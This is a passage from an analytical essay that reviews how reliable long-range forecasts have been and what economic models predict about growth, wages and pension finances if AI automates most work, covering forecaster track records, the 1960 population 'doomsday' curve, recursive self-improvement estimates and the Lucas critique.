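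On both subjects, the forecast horizon lay beyond twenty-five years, further than most sceptics would have guessed. Tetlock and colleagues caution against relying heavily on this result. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance, and they admit to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The nuclear result depends on three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Only the 1997 group received the border questions, so these did not cover the earlier break-up of the Soviet Union into fifteen states.

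The 1997 group also estimated the chance of nuclear war within ten years. The proliferation specialists put it at 5% and the others at 13%. There was no war, so the specialists scored better. If one had broken out before 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 (lower is better). People with good records from stable years earned them partly by predicting stability, and those predictions fail in the kind of period that worries believers in a singularity.

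For rare catastrophes, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score instead of the Brier score. If a catastrophe happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98 for a forecaster who gave it a 1% chance and 0.81 for one who gave it 10%, a small difference. The logarithmic score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the penalties become 4.6 and 2.3. A ministry that wants to know which advisers to trust about large breaks from trend should grade them this way, though it would still need some of these breaks to happen before it could grade them.

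### Grading the futurists

Forecasts about technology are more relevant here than forecasts about borders, but they have been graded much more roughly. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics answered that past thinkers had been bad at predicting the future, so he paid a small firm, Arb Research, to check. *The track record of futurists seems fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) covers the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, whom he chose because they were famous for their stories rather than for accurate predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions and rated each one for accuracy and difficulty. Nearly all the predictions were about events at least thirty years ahead.

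Asimov got about half of his forecasts right, including some that Karnofsky found far from obvious. Clarke was right about as often, but his correct forecasts were less impressive. Heinlein got about 35% right, including some forecasts like the absence of time travel. Karnofsky concluded that forecasters like these were mediocre but not hopeless, and that people who put serious work into forecasting AI should do better than novelists predicting casually.

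The percentages mean little unless we know how hard the predictions were, since getting half right is impressive only if many of them were long shots. Karnofsky acknowledged that he had no numerical benchmark and was making a judgement call. The difficulty ratings weren't stable either, as Arb lowered its rating for one of Clarke's predictions after Karnofsky had drafted his essay, and Karnofsky disagreed with the change.

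The programmer Dan Luu reached a much gloomier view in *Futurist predictions*, which graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old and clear enough to judge. Ray Kurzweil scored 7%, the physicist Michio Kaku 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. For contrast, Luu added some people he remembered as having done well, which he admits is a biased way to choose. The engineer Steve Yegge scored 50% on predictions about an industry he had worked in. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims, an approach that wouldn't help anyone foresee a singularity.

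Estimates of Kurzweil's accuracy depend heavily on the grader. He has claimed to be right 86% of the time. Luu checked the list of predictions that a supporter had cited for that figure and put the accuracy at 7%. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) reports that volunteers who assessed a different set, from Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, found his predictions "surprisingly good" but his own marking of them very inaccurate. Because careful people differ this widely about predictions whose dates have passed, it is hard to tell from this literature how far ahead technology forecasts hold up.

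Luu's explanation of why Kurzweil was wrong is more useful than the score. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that medicine was adding almost half a year to life expectancy every year, and that within ten years it would be adding more than a year every year, so people would gain time faster than they used it up. But life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and much of the worldwide increase came from poor countries catching up. By 2016, fifteen years after the original forecast, Kurzweil had postponed the date by eighteen years, from 2011 to 2029. According to Luu, he made the same mistake with computer chips, extending a curve while engineers who understood what produced it expected a slowdown.

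Another problem with predictions about AI itself is that they disagree widely. Armstrong and colleagues reviewed forecasts of when machines would match human thinking and found dates scattered over many decades. The dates did not converge, and experts' dates looked no different from other people's. No such machine existed in 2014, so nobody could say which dates were wrong, but dates so far apart can't mostly be right.

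Credentials would not have helped anyone choose between these forecasts. The people best placed to know wrote the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field. Armstrong and colleagues judge that it would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its time, but it was wildly wrong. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who attacked the field from outside, was far more accurate. It is therefore sensible to spread one's probabilities over more dates, but a ministry that does so still has to choose a pension rate when its forecast is "some time between five and fifty years".

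### The population curve that ended on 13 November 2026

One forecast of a singularity has a formula, a date and sixty-six years of data to compare it with. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that people who can communicate and cooperate make one another more productive, so a larger population should grow at a faster rate. That gives hyperbolic growth, and the curve that fitted best was

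N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / τ^0.99

where N is the number of people and τ is the number of years remaining until 2026.87. The decimal corresponds to 13 November 2026, when τ reaches zero and N becomes infinite. The typical gap between the curve and the historical estimates was about 7%.

For the middle of 2000, τ is 26.37. Raising it to the power 0.99 gives 25.5, and dividing 179 billion by the result gives 7.0 billion people. The next table shows the same calculation for other years, in billions of people, alongside a baseline in which population keeps growing at its 1950s rate. The baseline and the actual figures use current United Nations estimates.

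| Year (middle) | 1960 curve | Growth at the 1950s rate | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 9.4 | 7.9 |

The curve was about 11% too low in 1975, 14% too high in 2000, and more than three times too high in 2020. For the middle of 2026 it gives nearly 480 billion people, when there were about 8.3 billion. The baseline was more accurate in every row. By that test the curve never had a useful forecast horizon, yet for decades it looked like a success. In 1987, *Science* published a piece by Umpleby titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, by Willms, reports that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date.

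Alexander (2019) dates the break to 1961, about thirty years earlier than Willms does. The two dates are compatible because Alexander looked at whether growth was still speeding up, while Willms looked at the number of people. The curve required growth to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.8% in 2000 and 15.5% in 2020. Actual growth peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and then fell. Because growth had been above the curve's rate, population was ahead of the curve, which took decades to catch up.

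For most of history, more food meant more surviving children, and more people meant more inventions and so more food. In the twentieth century, couples across much of the world began choosing to have fewer children than they could feed, which demographers call the demographic transition. More wealth no longer led to more births, so the feedback stopped. The model's structure assumed that link, so better population estimates would not have fixed the error.

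The three researchers gave the date an uncertainty of five and a half years either way. This range covered errors in fitting the curve but assumed that the curve was the right one, so it left out the possibility that parents would change how many children they had. Singularity forecasts that give a narrow range of dates often also leave out the possibility that their curve is wrong.

A forecaster in 1960 who looked at what was happening in the richest countries, instead of the shape of the world total, would have had good grounds to doubt the population curve. Alexander notes that British growth had left its own hyperbola by about 1900 because families had become smaller. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing models of this sort by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would have survived. The population curve does badly on this test, since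 it's easy to imagine families becoming smaller a few generations earlier. By 2020, the curve would also have required the population to double in under five years, which is biologically impossible.

Other forecasters predicted long-range population quite well. Open Philanthropy's review includes a 1980 forecast that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, which proved about 3% too high twenty years later. Population changes slowly because most of the people who will be alive in twenty years are already alive. Tetlock picked borders and nuclear weapons because they also change slowly.

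Alexander doesn't think the episode rules out hyperbolic growth for good. Greater wealth stopped producing more researchers when rich people stopped having large families, but AI could let money buy researchers again. Growth models can explore whether that would restart the feedback, but they need to be checked for an assumption as fragile as the one about births.

### AI forecasts against outcomes

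Early AI forecasts mostly expected progress too soon. Alan Turing expected that by 2000 machines would pass his test of conversation about 30% of the time. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and in 1993 Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. None of these forecasts came true on time. Anyone who learned from them to discount bold claims about AI would have judged well in 2010 but underestimated the progress of the 2020s.

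In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, brought together 169 people for a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Some were specialists, and others were superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

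AI was an exception. According to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred, and the specialists 24.6%. Within three years of the forecasts, AI had progressed faster than both groups expected. Longterm Wiki also reports that the specialists' median estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. The groups' equal accuracy on 38 short-term questions doesn't show which of these long-term estimates is more reliable.

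Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) reports that the best forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress each year, and describes AI as an anomaly in which techniques that work everywhere else seem to break down. Its latest example is from summer 2026, when these forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a famous set of unsolved math problems, by the end of the year. AI forecasting systems have also underestimated AI progress, even though *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found the best of them statistically level with professional forecasters on general questions.

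One of two explanations Astral Codex Ten gives is that there was only a single mistake. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to each of four AI achievements and all four happen. If the four were independent, the chance of this was 1 in 10,000, and the forecaster is discredited. If all four depended on one thing, such as whether larger models would keep improving, the chance was about 1 in 10, and a competent forecaster will sometimes be that unlucky. If this explanation is right, the errors should even out over time.

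The other explanation is that good forecasters use the wrong method for AI. They usually start from how often something happened in the past and adjust a little for present circumstances. People did better on AI when they reasoned from one big idea, that more computing power and data would keep producing more capable systems. But Luu found that most futurists failed because they relied on a few big ideas. The first explanation is harder to believe now than it was in 2023, after several more years of errors in the same direction. It could still be right, because those years may all belong to one long run of unexpectedly fast progress.

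Some recent forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two and a half years. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, two years of progress in the scenario would take about three. This error is much smaller than Turing's, but it had only a few months to grow, and small early errors have large effects later in a scenario where progress speeds itself up.

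Forecasts can also change a lot before there is any outcome to test them against. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the median date for the first general AI system was around the middle of the century in 2020. By 2025 it was in the early 2030s. The two dates are nearly twenty years apart, so at least one must be wrong by nearly a decade. A planner who had treated the 2020 date as fixed would have had to redo the plan within five years. Such a large revision is reasonable when the evidence has changed, but it should make people wary of treating the current median as reliable.

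The usual advice to average many opinions wouldn't have fixed either kind of error. Averaging helps when people make different mistakes that cancel out. In the tournament, most people erred in the same direction, and in Tetlock's long-range study, even the pooled forecasts depended on borders and arsenals changing for familiar reasons.

### How acceleration shortens the horizon

Studies of forecasting measure how far ahead forecasts reach in calendar years, but forecasts fail because things change, and some years bring more change than others. Suppose forecasts about some subject are useful across five years of change at today's pace. If the pace became ten times faster, the same amount of change would fit into six months, and a five-year plan would be obsolete within a year.

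A sudden tenfold jump is less plausible than a gradual one. Suppose instead that the pace starts at today's level and doubles every year. After t years it is 2^t times today's, and the total change up to year T is the area under that curve:

(2^T − 1) / ln 2

Setting this equal to 5 gives 2^T = 1 + 5 ln 2 ≈ 4.47, so the horizon T is about 2.2 years. Doubling forecasters' skill, so that they could predict across ten years of today's change, would extend the horizon only to 3.0 years. A fivefold improvement, to twenty-five years of today's change, would extend it to 4.2. The horizon also shrinks as the pace of change rises. After two years, when the pace is four times today's, forecasters with the original five-year skill could see only about eleven months ahead.

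The same thing happens to the risk that a structural assumption fails. Tetlock and colleagues give the standard formula for the total risk over T years at f per year, 1 − (1 − f)^T, which assumes that the annual risk never changes. An analyst who measured a 1% risk in the first year and applied the formula would put the five-year risk at 4.9%. If the annual risk instead doubled each year, reaching 16% in the fifth, the five-year risk would be about 28%, and the analyst would be too confident in the model.

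These figures are illustrations. Nobody has established that five years is the right starting point, and the futurist studies are too crude to supply a better one. The weakest assumption is that all kinds of change speed up together. Even during a rapid advance in AI, pregnancies would take nine months, elections would fall on fixed dates, court cases would wait for hearings, and the concrete for a power station would need time to set. A forecast of next year's births might therefore hold up even if a forecast of next year's software became worthless within weeks.

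Forecasts about slow-changing subjects are reliable only while fast-changing ones don't affect them. In the population case, births had followed food supplies for thousands of years before they responded to schooling, wages and contraception. A large change in medicine or work could similarly alter what drives other quantities that now seem steady.

The finance ministry could therefore use a different horizon for each input. Workers who are thirty in 2026 will be sixty-five in 2061. Apart from future migrants, the ministry can count them all today, so it can estimate the number of new pensioners that year fairly well unless death rates or migration change drastically. Their earnings until then, and whether wages will still fund their pensions, depend on the inputs most exposed to AI, and the ministry might have trouble defending a forecast of those inputs even for 2029.

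## What do economic models predict when AI can do most work?

The pension ministry needs to know how fast the economy will grow and what share of its income will go to wages. Economists have modelled both for a world in which machines can do most work. Their predictions for growth range from close to today's rate to infinite output within decades, and their predictions for the labour share range from near 100% to near zero. Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about a few numbers that nobody has yet measured for this technology.

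### Growth as a market for investment

Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow explosively. He modeled growth as a market in which technology determines the available investment projects, ranked by profitability, and savers decide how far down the list to invest. Because savers would rather have things now than later, they want a return somewhat above their discount rate, which he put at about 3% a year.

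An economy of this kind has a slow mode and a fast mode. In the slow mode, where Hanson placed the world of 1998, people's impatience determines the return on investment. Better technology increases investment but barely changes the return. Even a brilliant invention may change little, because rivals race to be first and start each project as soon as it is barely worth starting, which eliminates the extra profit. Growth rises sharply only if technology improves the worst project that anyone still funds, so the technology has to be useful almost everywhere. Nearly free electricity wouldn't be enough, since most of what consumers pay for is delivery. In the fast mode, people already invest about as much as they can, so better technology raises the return and growth can become very fast.

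With his standard assumption about people's dislike of risk, the equations reduce to

A = (p − n) / (i − s)

where A is the total yearly return on capital, p is the discount rate (3%), n is population growth (1.4% in 1995), s is the share of capital that goes into making more capital, and i is the share of an investment's benefits that the investor keeps. Hanson guessed that i was 50% and inferred that s was 34%. That gives a return of 10% and growth of 2% a year per person. If technology offered enough good projects to bring s up to 45%, the return would be 32% and growth 13%. At 49% they would be 160% and 77%. Everything depends on how close s gets to i, and i is a guess.

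Hanson also estimated that s had risen from 34% of i in 1825 to 68% in 1995. If that trend continued in a straight line, s would equal i around 2150. Bostrom objected that the line had only three usable data points, and Hanson didn't dispute it. He was already working on another approach, which describes history as a series of exponential growth modes. The Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2* quotes a later version, in which farming sped up growth about 250-fold and industry about 60-fold. Hanson said another jump of that size would cut the economy's doubling time from fifteen years to between a week and a month, though dividing fifteen years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. The jump might come this century. Hanson's two models thus give very different dates, and the later one relies on only two past jumps.

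### One exponent

A simpler approach leaves out investors and applies the general growth equation, dA/dt = kA^r, to the economy's output. Writing r as 1 + e, so that e = 0 is ordinary exponential growth, gives

dx/dt = g x^(1+e)

Here x is output compared with today's, so it starts at 1, and g is today's growth rate. The growth rate at any later time is g times x^e, which means that each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^e. If e is 0.1, each doubling raises the growth rate by 7%; if e is 1, each doubling doubles it. For any positive e the solution is

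x = (1 − e g t)^(−1/e)

which becomes infinite after 1/(e g) years. The table uses a starting growth rate of 3%.

| e | Output after 10 years | After 30 years | After 60 years | Blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.32 | 2.1 | 3.6 | never |
| 0 | 1.35 | 2.5 | 6.0 | never |
| 0.1 | 1.36 | 2.6 | 7.3 | year 333 |
| 0.5 | 1.38 | 3.3 | 100 | year 67 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 10 | no value | year 33 |

Sandberg found the same pattern in the models he reviewed, where even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. But when e is −0.5, growth is only quadratic, as Ord notes for this family of equations.

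The exponent e combines two opposing effects. A larger economy can fund more research, and if machines can do research, it can add as many researchers as it can build, which raises e. But each discovery also uses up an easy idea and leaves harder ones, which lowers e. If the two effects cancel out, e is zero. If discoveries get harder fast enough, e is negative and growth slows as the economy gets larger.

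### Do ideas run out too fast?

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad thinks the downward force will be stronger, because discoveries get harder to make. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced over forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the research needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years rose eighteen-fold.

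He argues that replacing the researchers with machines wouldn't avoid this difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves, whoever works on them. The one advantage he grants machines is that they can master a large body of existing knowledge more easily than people can. His argument is about growth in machine intelligence, and he sets aside weaker claims about economic growth, which he considers contentious but worth taking seriously. But the fishing argument applies to any kind of research, so it is relevant to e in both cases.

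The chip figures show severe diminishing returns, but even a weak feedback could have made up for them. Over those 43 years, research effort rose eighteen-fold while the number of transistors on a chip rose about three million-fold, so the number of transistors doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. If chips had supplied the research effort themselves, they would have had to double that effort only once for every five doublings in the number of transistors to keep progress at the same pace with no extra people.

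Thorstad replies that more transistors don't bring proportionally more intelligence. The best chips had about 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power brought roughly linear improvement. But whether a linear improvement is small depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. The scale that matters for the feedback is how much extra research a better system can do.

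### Does AI research already sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues made a rough attempt to work this out from public data in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026). They study a loop in which research effort makes algorithms more efficient, more efficient algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. More efficient algorithms here means that developers need less computing to train a system of a given quality. The paper examines whether this loop could keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in human staff or computing, which amounts to asking whether e is above zero for AI research.

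They estimate the first link from the recent past, when algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. Effort had to double each time efficiency doubled, or progress would have slowed. For the second link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI systems into a single score. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so the loop sustains itself if 4.5 more points are enough to double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, differ by one point.

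The third link is the hard one to measure. Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that they were about four times as productive with Claude. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, when the benefits of AI to engineers were still in doubt. The gain comes to 9% per point, and at this rate doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about half, but the loop needs it to double. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

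This conclusion is quite fragile because estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a lot. Cunningham and colleagues list one in which efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still only tripled, the threshold would fall from 15% to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. A twofold productivity gain, the top of the range in a broader survey of technical workers, works out to 4% per point and would be below both thresholds.

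The 9% is also an average over more than a year, but whether the loop sustains itself now depends on the latest points. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight of the sixteen points, the recent rate would be about 17%, which is above the original threshold. There is some evidence that AI's contribution has grown quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. But this could also mean that research effort has lately grown much faster than threefold a year, in which case each unit of effort is achieving less than the calculation implies.

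Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. If training a system involved two processes that each took half of the computing, and AI cut one of them to a thousandth of its computing but couldn't improve the other, overall efficiency would not quite double. The second process would then limit further gains. Thorstad similarly argues that if nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps could speed up without limit, the whole algorithm could become only ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts". They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI could improve very quickly at writing efficient code, proving theorems and other work that a computer can check, while hospitals and building sites changed slowly. A ministry therefore couldn't infer from faster AI research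 that national income was about to grow faster too.

AI companies with higher revenue can buy more computers, which creates another feedback loop. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson and Halperin, April 2026) combines this loop with feedback between different fields of research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks didn't prevent it if automation spread to more tasks quickly enough. The six-year figure depends on the simulation's settings, but the result shows that a loop that can't sustain itself alone may do so when combined with others.

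A similar effect can occur between companies. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI progress with a reproduction number like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size. If companies learn from one another, the number can be above 1 for the whole field while it is below 1 for every company, so a company that measured only its own number could miss an acceleration it was helping to cause. In this model, a company can also progress faster because its research is more productive to begin with, without any change in whether improvements compound, so fast progress is not evidence that improvement is self-sustaining.

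### Who receives the income

Growth models predict the size of the economy, but a pension system that taxes wages also depends on how income is divided between capital and labour. Economists study this division using the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which measures how easily firms can replace one with the other. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of capital and firms respond by using 2% more capital per worker, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

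The standard way to study this is a production function in which the elasticity, σ, is constant:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a sets capital's starting share. If firms pay workers and owners of capital what each adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^ρ. Suppose capital starts with a third of income, so the ratio is 0.5, and capital per worker then rises a hundredfold while nothing else changes. At an elasticity of 2, ρ is 0.5, so the ratio rises by a factor of 100^0.5, or 10, to reach 5, and capital's share becomes five-sixths. The table shows this case and three others.

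| Elasticity | Capital's share of income | Output per worker | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Infinite | 98% | 34 times as high | unchanged |

At low elasticity, capital becomes so plentiful compared with the people who can use it that it earns almost nothing. At high elasticity, it keeps earning as it accumulates, and its owners end up with most of the income. Wages can still rise. When the elasticity is 2, labour's share of income falls from 67% to 17%, but the wage quadruples because the economy has grown so much. A wage tax at a constant rate would then raise four times as much money, but only a quarter as much relative to national income. Pensioners supported by that tax would be much richer than today's pensioners, though still much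 poorer than shareholders.

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel apply this to inequality. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that, without strong redistribution or shocks such as large wars, inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer adds little to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, returns fell and wages rose. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%. A review they cite, covering 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital is not highly substitutable for labour.

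Some economic models predict that once AI and robots can do all the work, a new machine will no longer need a worker to be useful, so capital can accumulate without driving down its own return. People's income would then depend on their wealth, which is distributed far less equally than income is now. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (everyone has the same) to 1 (one person has everything), is 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. If everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75, higher than any country has recorded.

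The mix of assets people actually hold would make inequality worse, because poorer households have much of their wealth in houses, which contribute nothing to an automated economy, while the rich hold shares. The gap would then widen with each generation, because some people save more than others and large investors get better opportunities. Trammell and Patel also expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones, because poor countries now catch up by importing equipment that makes their underused labour productive. Their main remedy is a steeply progressive global tax on capital, which would be hard to enforce because capital that no longer depends on local workers can go anywhere.

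The argument holds only if machines become good substitutes for people across nearly the whole economy and ownership stays concentrated. Trammell and Patel acknowledge that if people remained essential for even some important goods, spending could shift towards those goods and labour's share of income could rise. If everybody owned an equal slice of all capital, capital's share could reach 100% without creating any inequality. Nearly all the statistics point against future substitution, so their case for it relies on what full automation means. That is reasonable for the end point, but it leaves open how long an economy might spend with 90% of its work automated and wages soaring for the remaining 10%.

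### Wages tied to the price of computing

*We Won't be Missed* (2025), by the economist Pascual Restrepo, models what happens to wages once AI can do every kind of work. In the model, each task needs either human labour or a certain amount of computing, and computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. Restrepo divides work into two kinds. *Bottleneck* work, such as producing food and energy, keeping order or advancing science, is essential for growth. An economy can keep growing without any increase in *supplementary* work, which might include live performance, hospitality or crafts, and perhaps academic economics.

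He shows that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work, so only supplementary work can remain exclusively human. If people alone did an essential task, its output would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the imbalance would get worse until it became worthwhile to put computers on that task too. This prevents people and machines from dividing the essential tasks between them in the way that trading countries specialise.

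In the model, people still earn wages. Suppose the computing needed to do an hour of a surveyor's work rents for $40. A firm won't pay the surveyor more than $40, because it could rent the computing instead. Competition keeps the wage from falling much below $40, because hiring a surveyor for less frees computing worth $40 elsewhere. Workers move to whichever of their possible tasks saves the most computing. People whose work hasn't been automated earn less than it would cost to replace them with computing, since otherwise firms would have automated their work too.

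Total output then becomes the sum of what computers produce and what people would be worth as computers, much like the bottom row of the elasticity table. The human part is fixed and the computing part keeps growing, so labour's share of income goes to zero. Restrepo puts the human brain at 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10^21. If replacing a person takes as much computing as a brain performs, eight billion people are worth 80,000 to 8 million times as much as all those computers. Labour's share can't fall to half until computing has grown by that factor. This would take about nine to thirteen years if computing grew 3.3 times a year, which is the recent growth rate of AI computing in an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. It would take 33 to 46 years if computing only doubled every two years, while the ministry's thirty-year-olds retire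 in 35. These figures assume that AI can already do everything, so they cover only how long computing would remain scarce after that.

Restrepo also argues that total wages can't end up lower than before AGI. If they did, a representative group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what such a group produced before, and be better off. The argument doesn't protect each worker's wages. For example, a surveyor's pay would fall if the cost of using computers fell faster for surveying than for other work. The argument also assumes that labour and computing are the only scarce resources. If people in the zone had to outbid data centres for land and energy, the argument would show only that the sum of wages and income from those resources can't fall, so people who own no land could end up worse off.

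The transition to this end point could be gradual or abrupt. If AI can do tasks before there is enough computing power to use it widely, automation spreads gradually and total wages rise throughout. If computing power is plentiful before the algorithms exist, each breakthrough displaces workers at once. A group's wage always drops when AI takes over the last task that only its members could do, because their pay until then included a scarcity premium.

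Restrepo predicts less dramatic growth than Davidson and Halperin do. When AI also does science, output in his model grows at (1 + 1/β) times the rate of computing power, where β measures how quickly discoveries get harder. If computing power grows by 20% a year and β is 1, output grows by 40%. Output explodes only if computing power does, but Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on computers at a steady price, higher output would make computing power grow faster, and output in his equations would become infinite at a finite date for any positive β. The economy plainly does spend some of its output on computers, so whether growth explodes depends on whether power stations and chip factories can keep up with the spending, which Restrepo does not model.

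### What could be measured now

The 2,419 estimates of the elasticity of substitution describe machines that need people to run them. They are probably about right for forklifts and spreadsheets, but more such estimates wouldn't reveal the elasticity for a machine that runs itself. Data on past research have the same limitation, because people did nearly all of that research. These models also leave out changes in who enforces property rights or who controls the machines, which could matter more than any elasticity.

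New data could still narrow the range. Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could publish without giving away much: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They found almost no public data on how much companies spend running AI for their own research. An experiment that randomly varied research teams' staff and computing would show whether one can replace the other, but it would be expensive. It would be cheaper to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with both. If doubling either one alone would help little, faster progress requires more of both, and adding AI researchers won't speed it up much without more computing.

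Burtsev would also measure how long a development cycle takes and how much of each improvement carries over to the next system. Repeating these measurements would be more useful than making them once, because the current dispute is largely about whether the feedback has strengthened over the past year.

Wages are easier to study because firms that use AI alongside human staff already know what they spend on people and on computing for each kind of task. A national statistics office could collect both figures every quarter. If pay for a task began to follow the price of the computing that can do it, Restrepo's ceiling would be visible in that occupation years before it appeared in labour's share of national income.

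## Which assumptions of those models might stop holding?

Quarterly figures on pay and computing costs would help a ministry whose model is right but needs better data, and would do little if the model is wrong. Suppose its economists publish a 95% range for wage-tax revenue in 2045, and there is a one-in-five chance that something their model takes as fixed will have changed by then. The range has about a 76% chance of containing the true figure (95% of 80%), plus a small allowance for cases where the assumption has changed but the range is right by luck. More wage data would narrow the range and make the forecast look more precise, but it would not reduce the largest risk, which is the one-in-five chance that the assumption fails.

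### When the rules change

Economists have known about a version of this problem since 1976, when Robert Lucas criticised the way governments used statistical models to choose policies. *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics* (Sargent, 1980) explains it with American football. A team gets four attempts, or downs, to move the ball ten yards. If it is still well short on the fourth, it usually punts, kicking the ball away so that the other side starts further back. Sargent described a season in which Houston, deep in its own half, punted on fourth down 100% of the time in one game and 93% in the next. Someone who knew nothing about football could use those figures to predict more punting the following week.

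He then imagined that the league announced before that game that teams would now have six downs. Houston would rarely punt on fourth down, because it would have two more attempts. The old percentages would be useless, however many games they covered, but somebody who knew what the team was trying to achieve could still make a good prediction.

Lucas argued that economic habits are responses to rules, so a relation that economists estimate under one policy can vanish under another. He also argued that the features that make a model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its value for judging a new policy. If a model has forecast twenty annual budgets well, we know only that it works under the rules of those years.

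People can also respond before the change arrives. Today's figures on household saving come from workers who expect to earn until they retire. If many of them believed that machines would take their jobs within ten years, they might save far more, or borrow against the wealth they expected AI to bring. Either way, today's figures would no longer predict how much households save, even before any jobs were lost.

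Lucas's remedy was to rely only on models based on "deep parameters", which are people's tastes, the available technology and the limits on resources. He concluded that only these models could guide policy reliably, as the economics blog Uneasy Money explains in *All New Classical Models Are Subject to the Lucas Critique* (2015). But a singularity is a change in technology, and it might also change tastes, which would leave resource limits as the only stable parameter.

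### Assumptions that nobody states

In February 2026 Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, argued that most economic modelling of the world after AGI is "irrelevant or actively misleading". In his description, an economist reduces a complicated world to about ten numbers and a few differential equations. The mathematics is usually right, but choosing what to leave out is hard, and economists made those choices for a world run by people. Many of the choices are so familiar that papers don't mention them. Kulveit grants that this approach mostly worked for earlier technologies, when enthusiasts predicted upheaval but the basic structure of the economy stayed the same.

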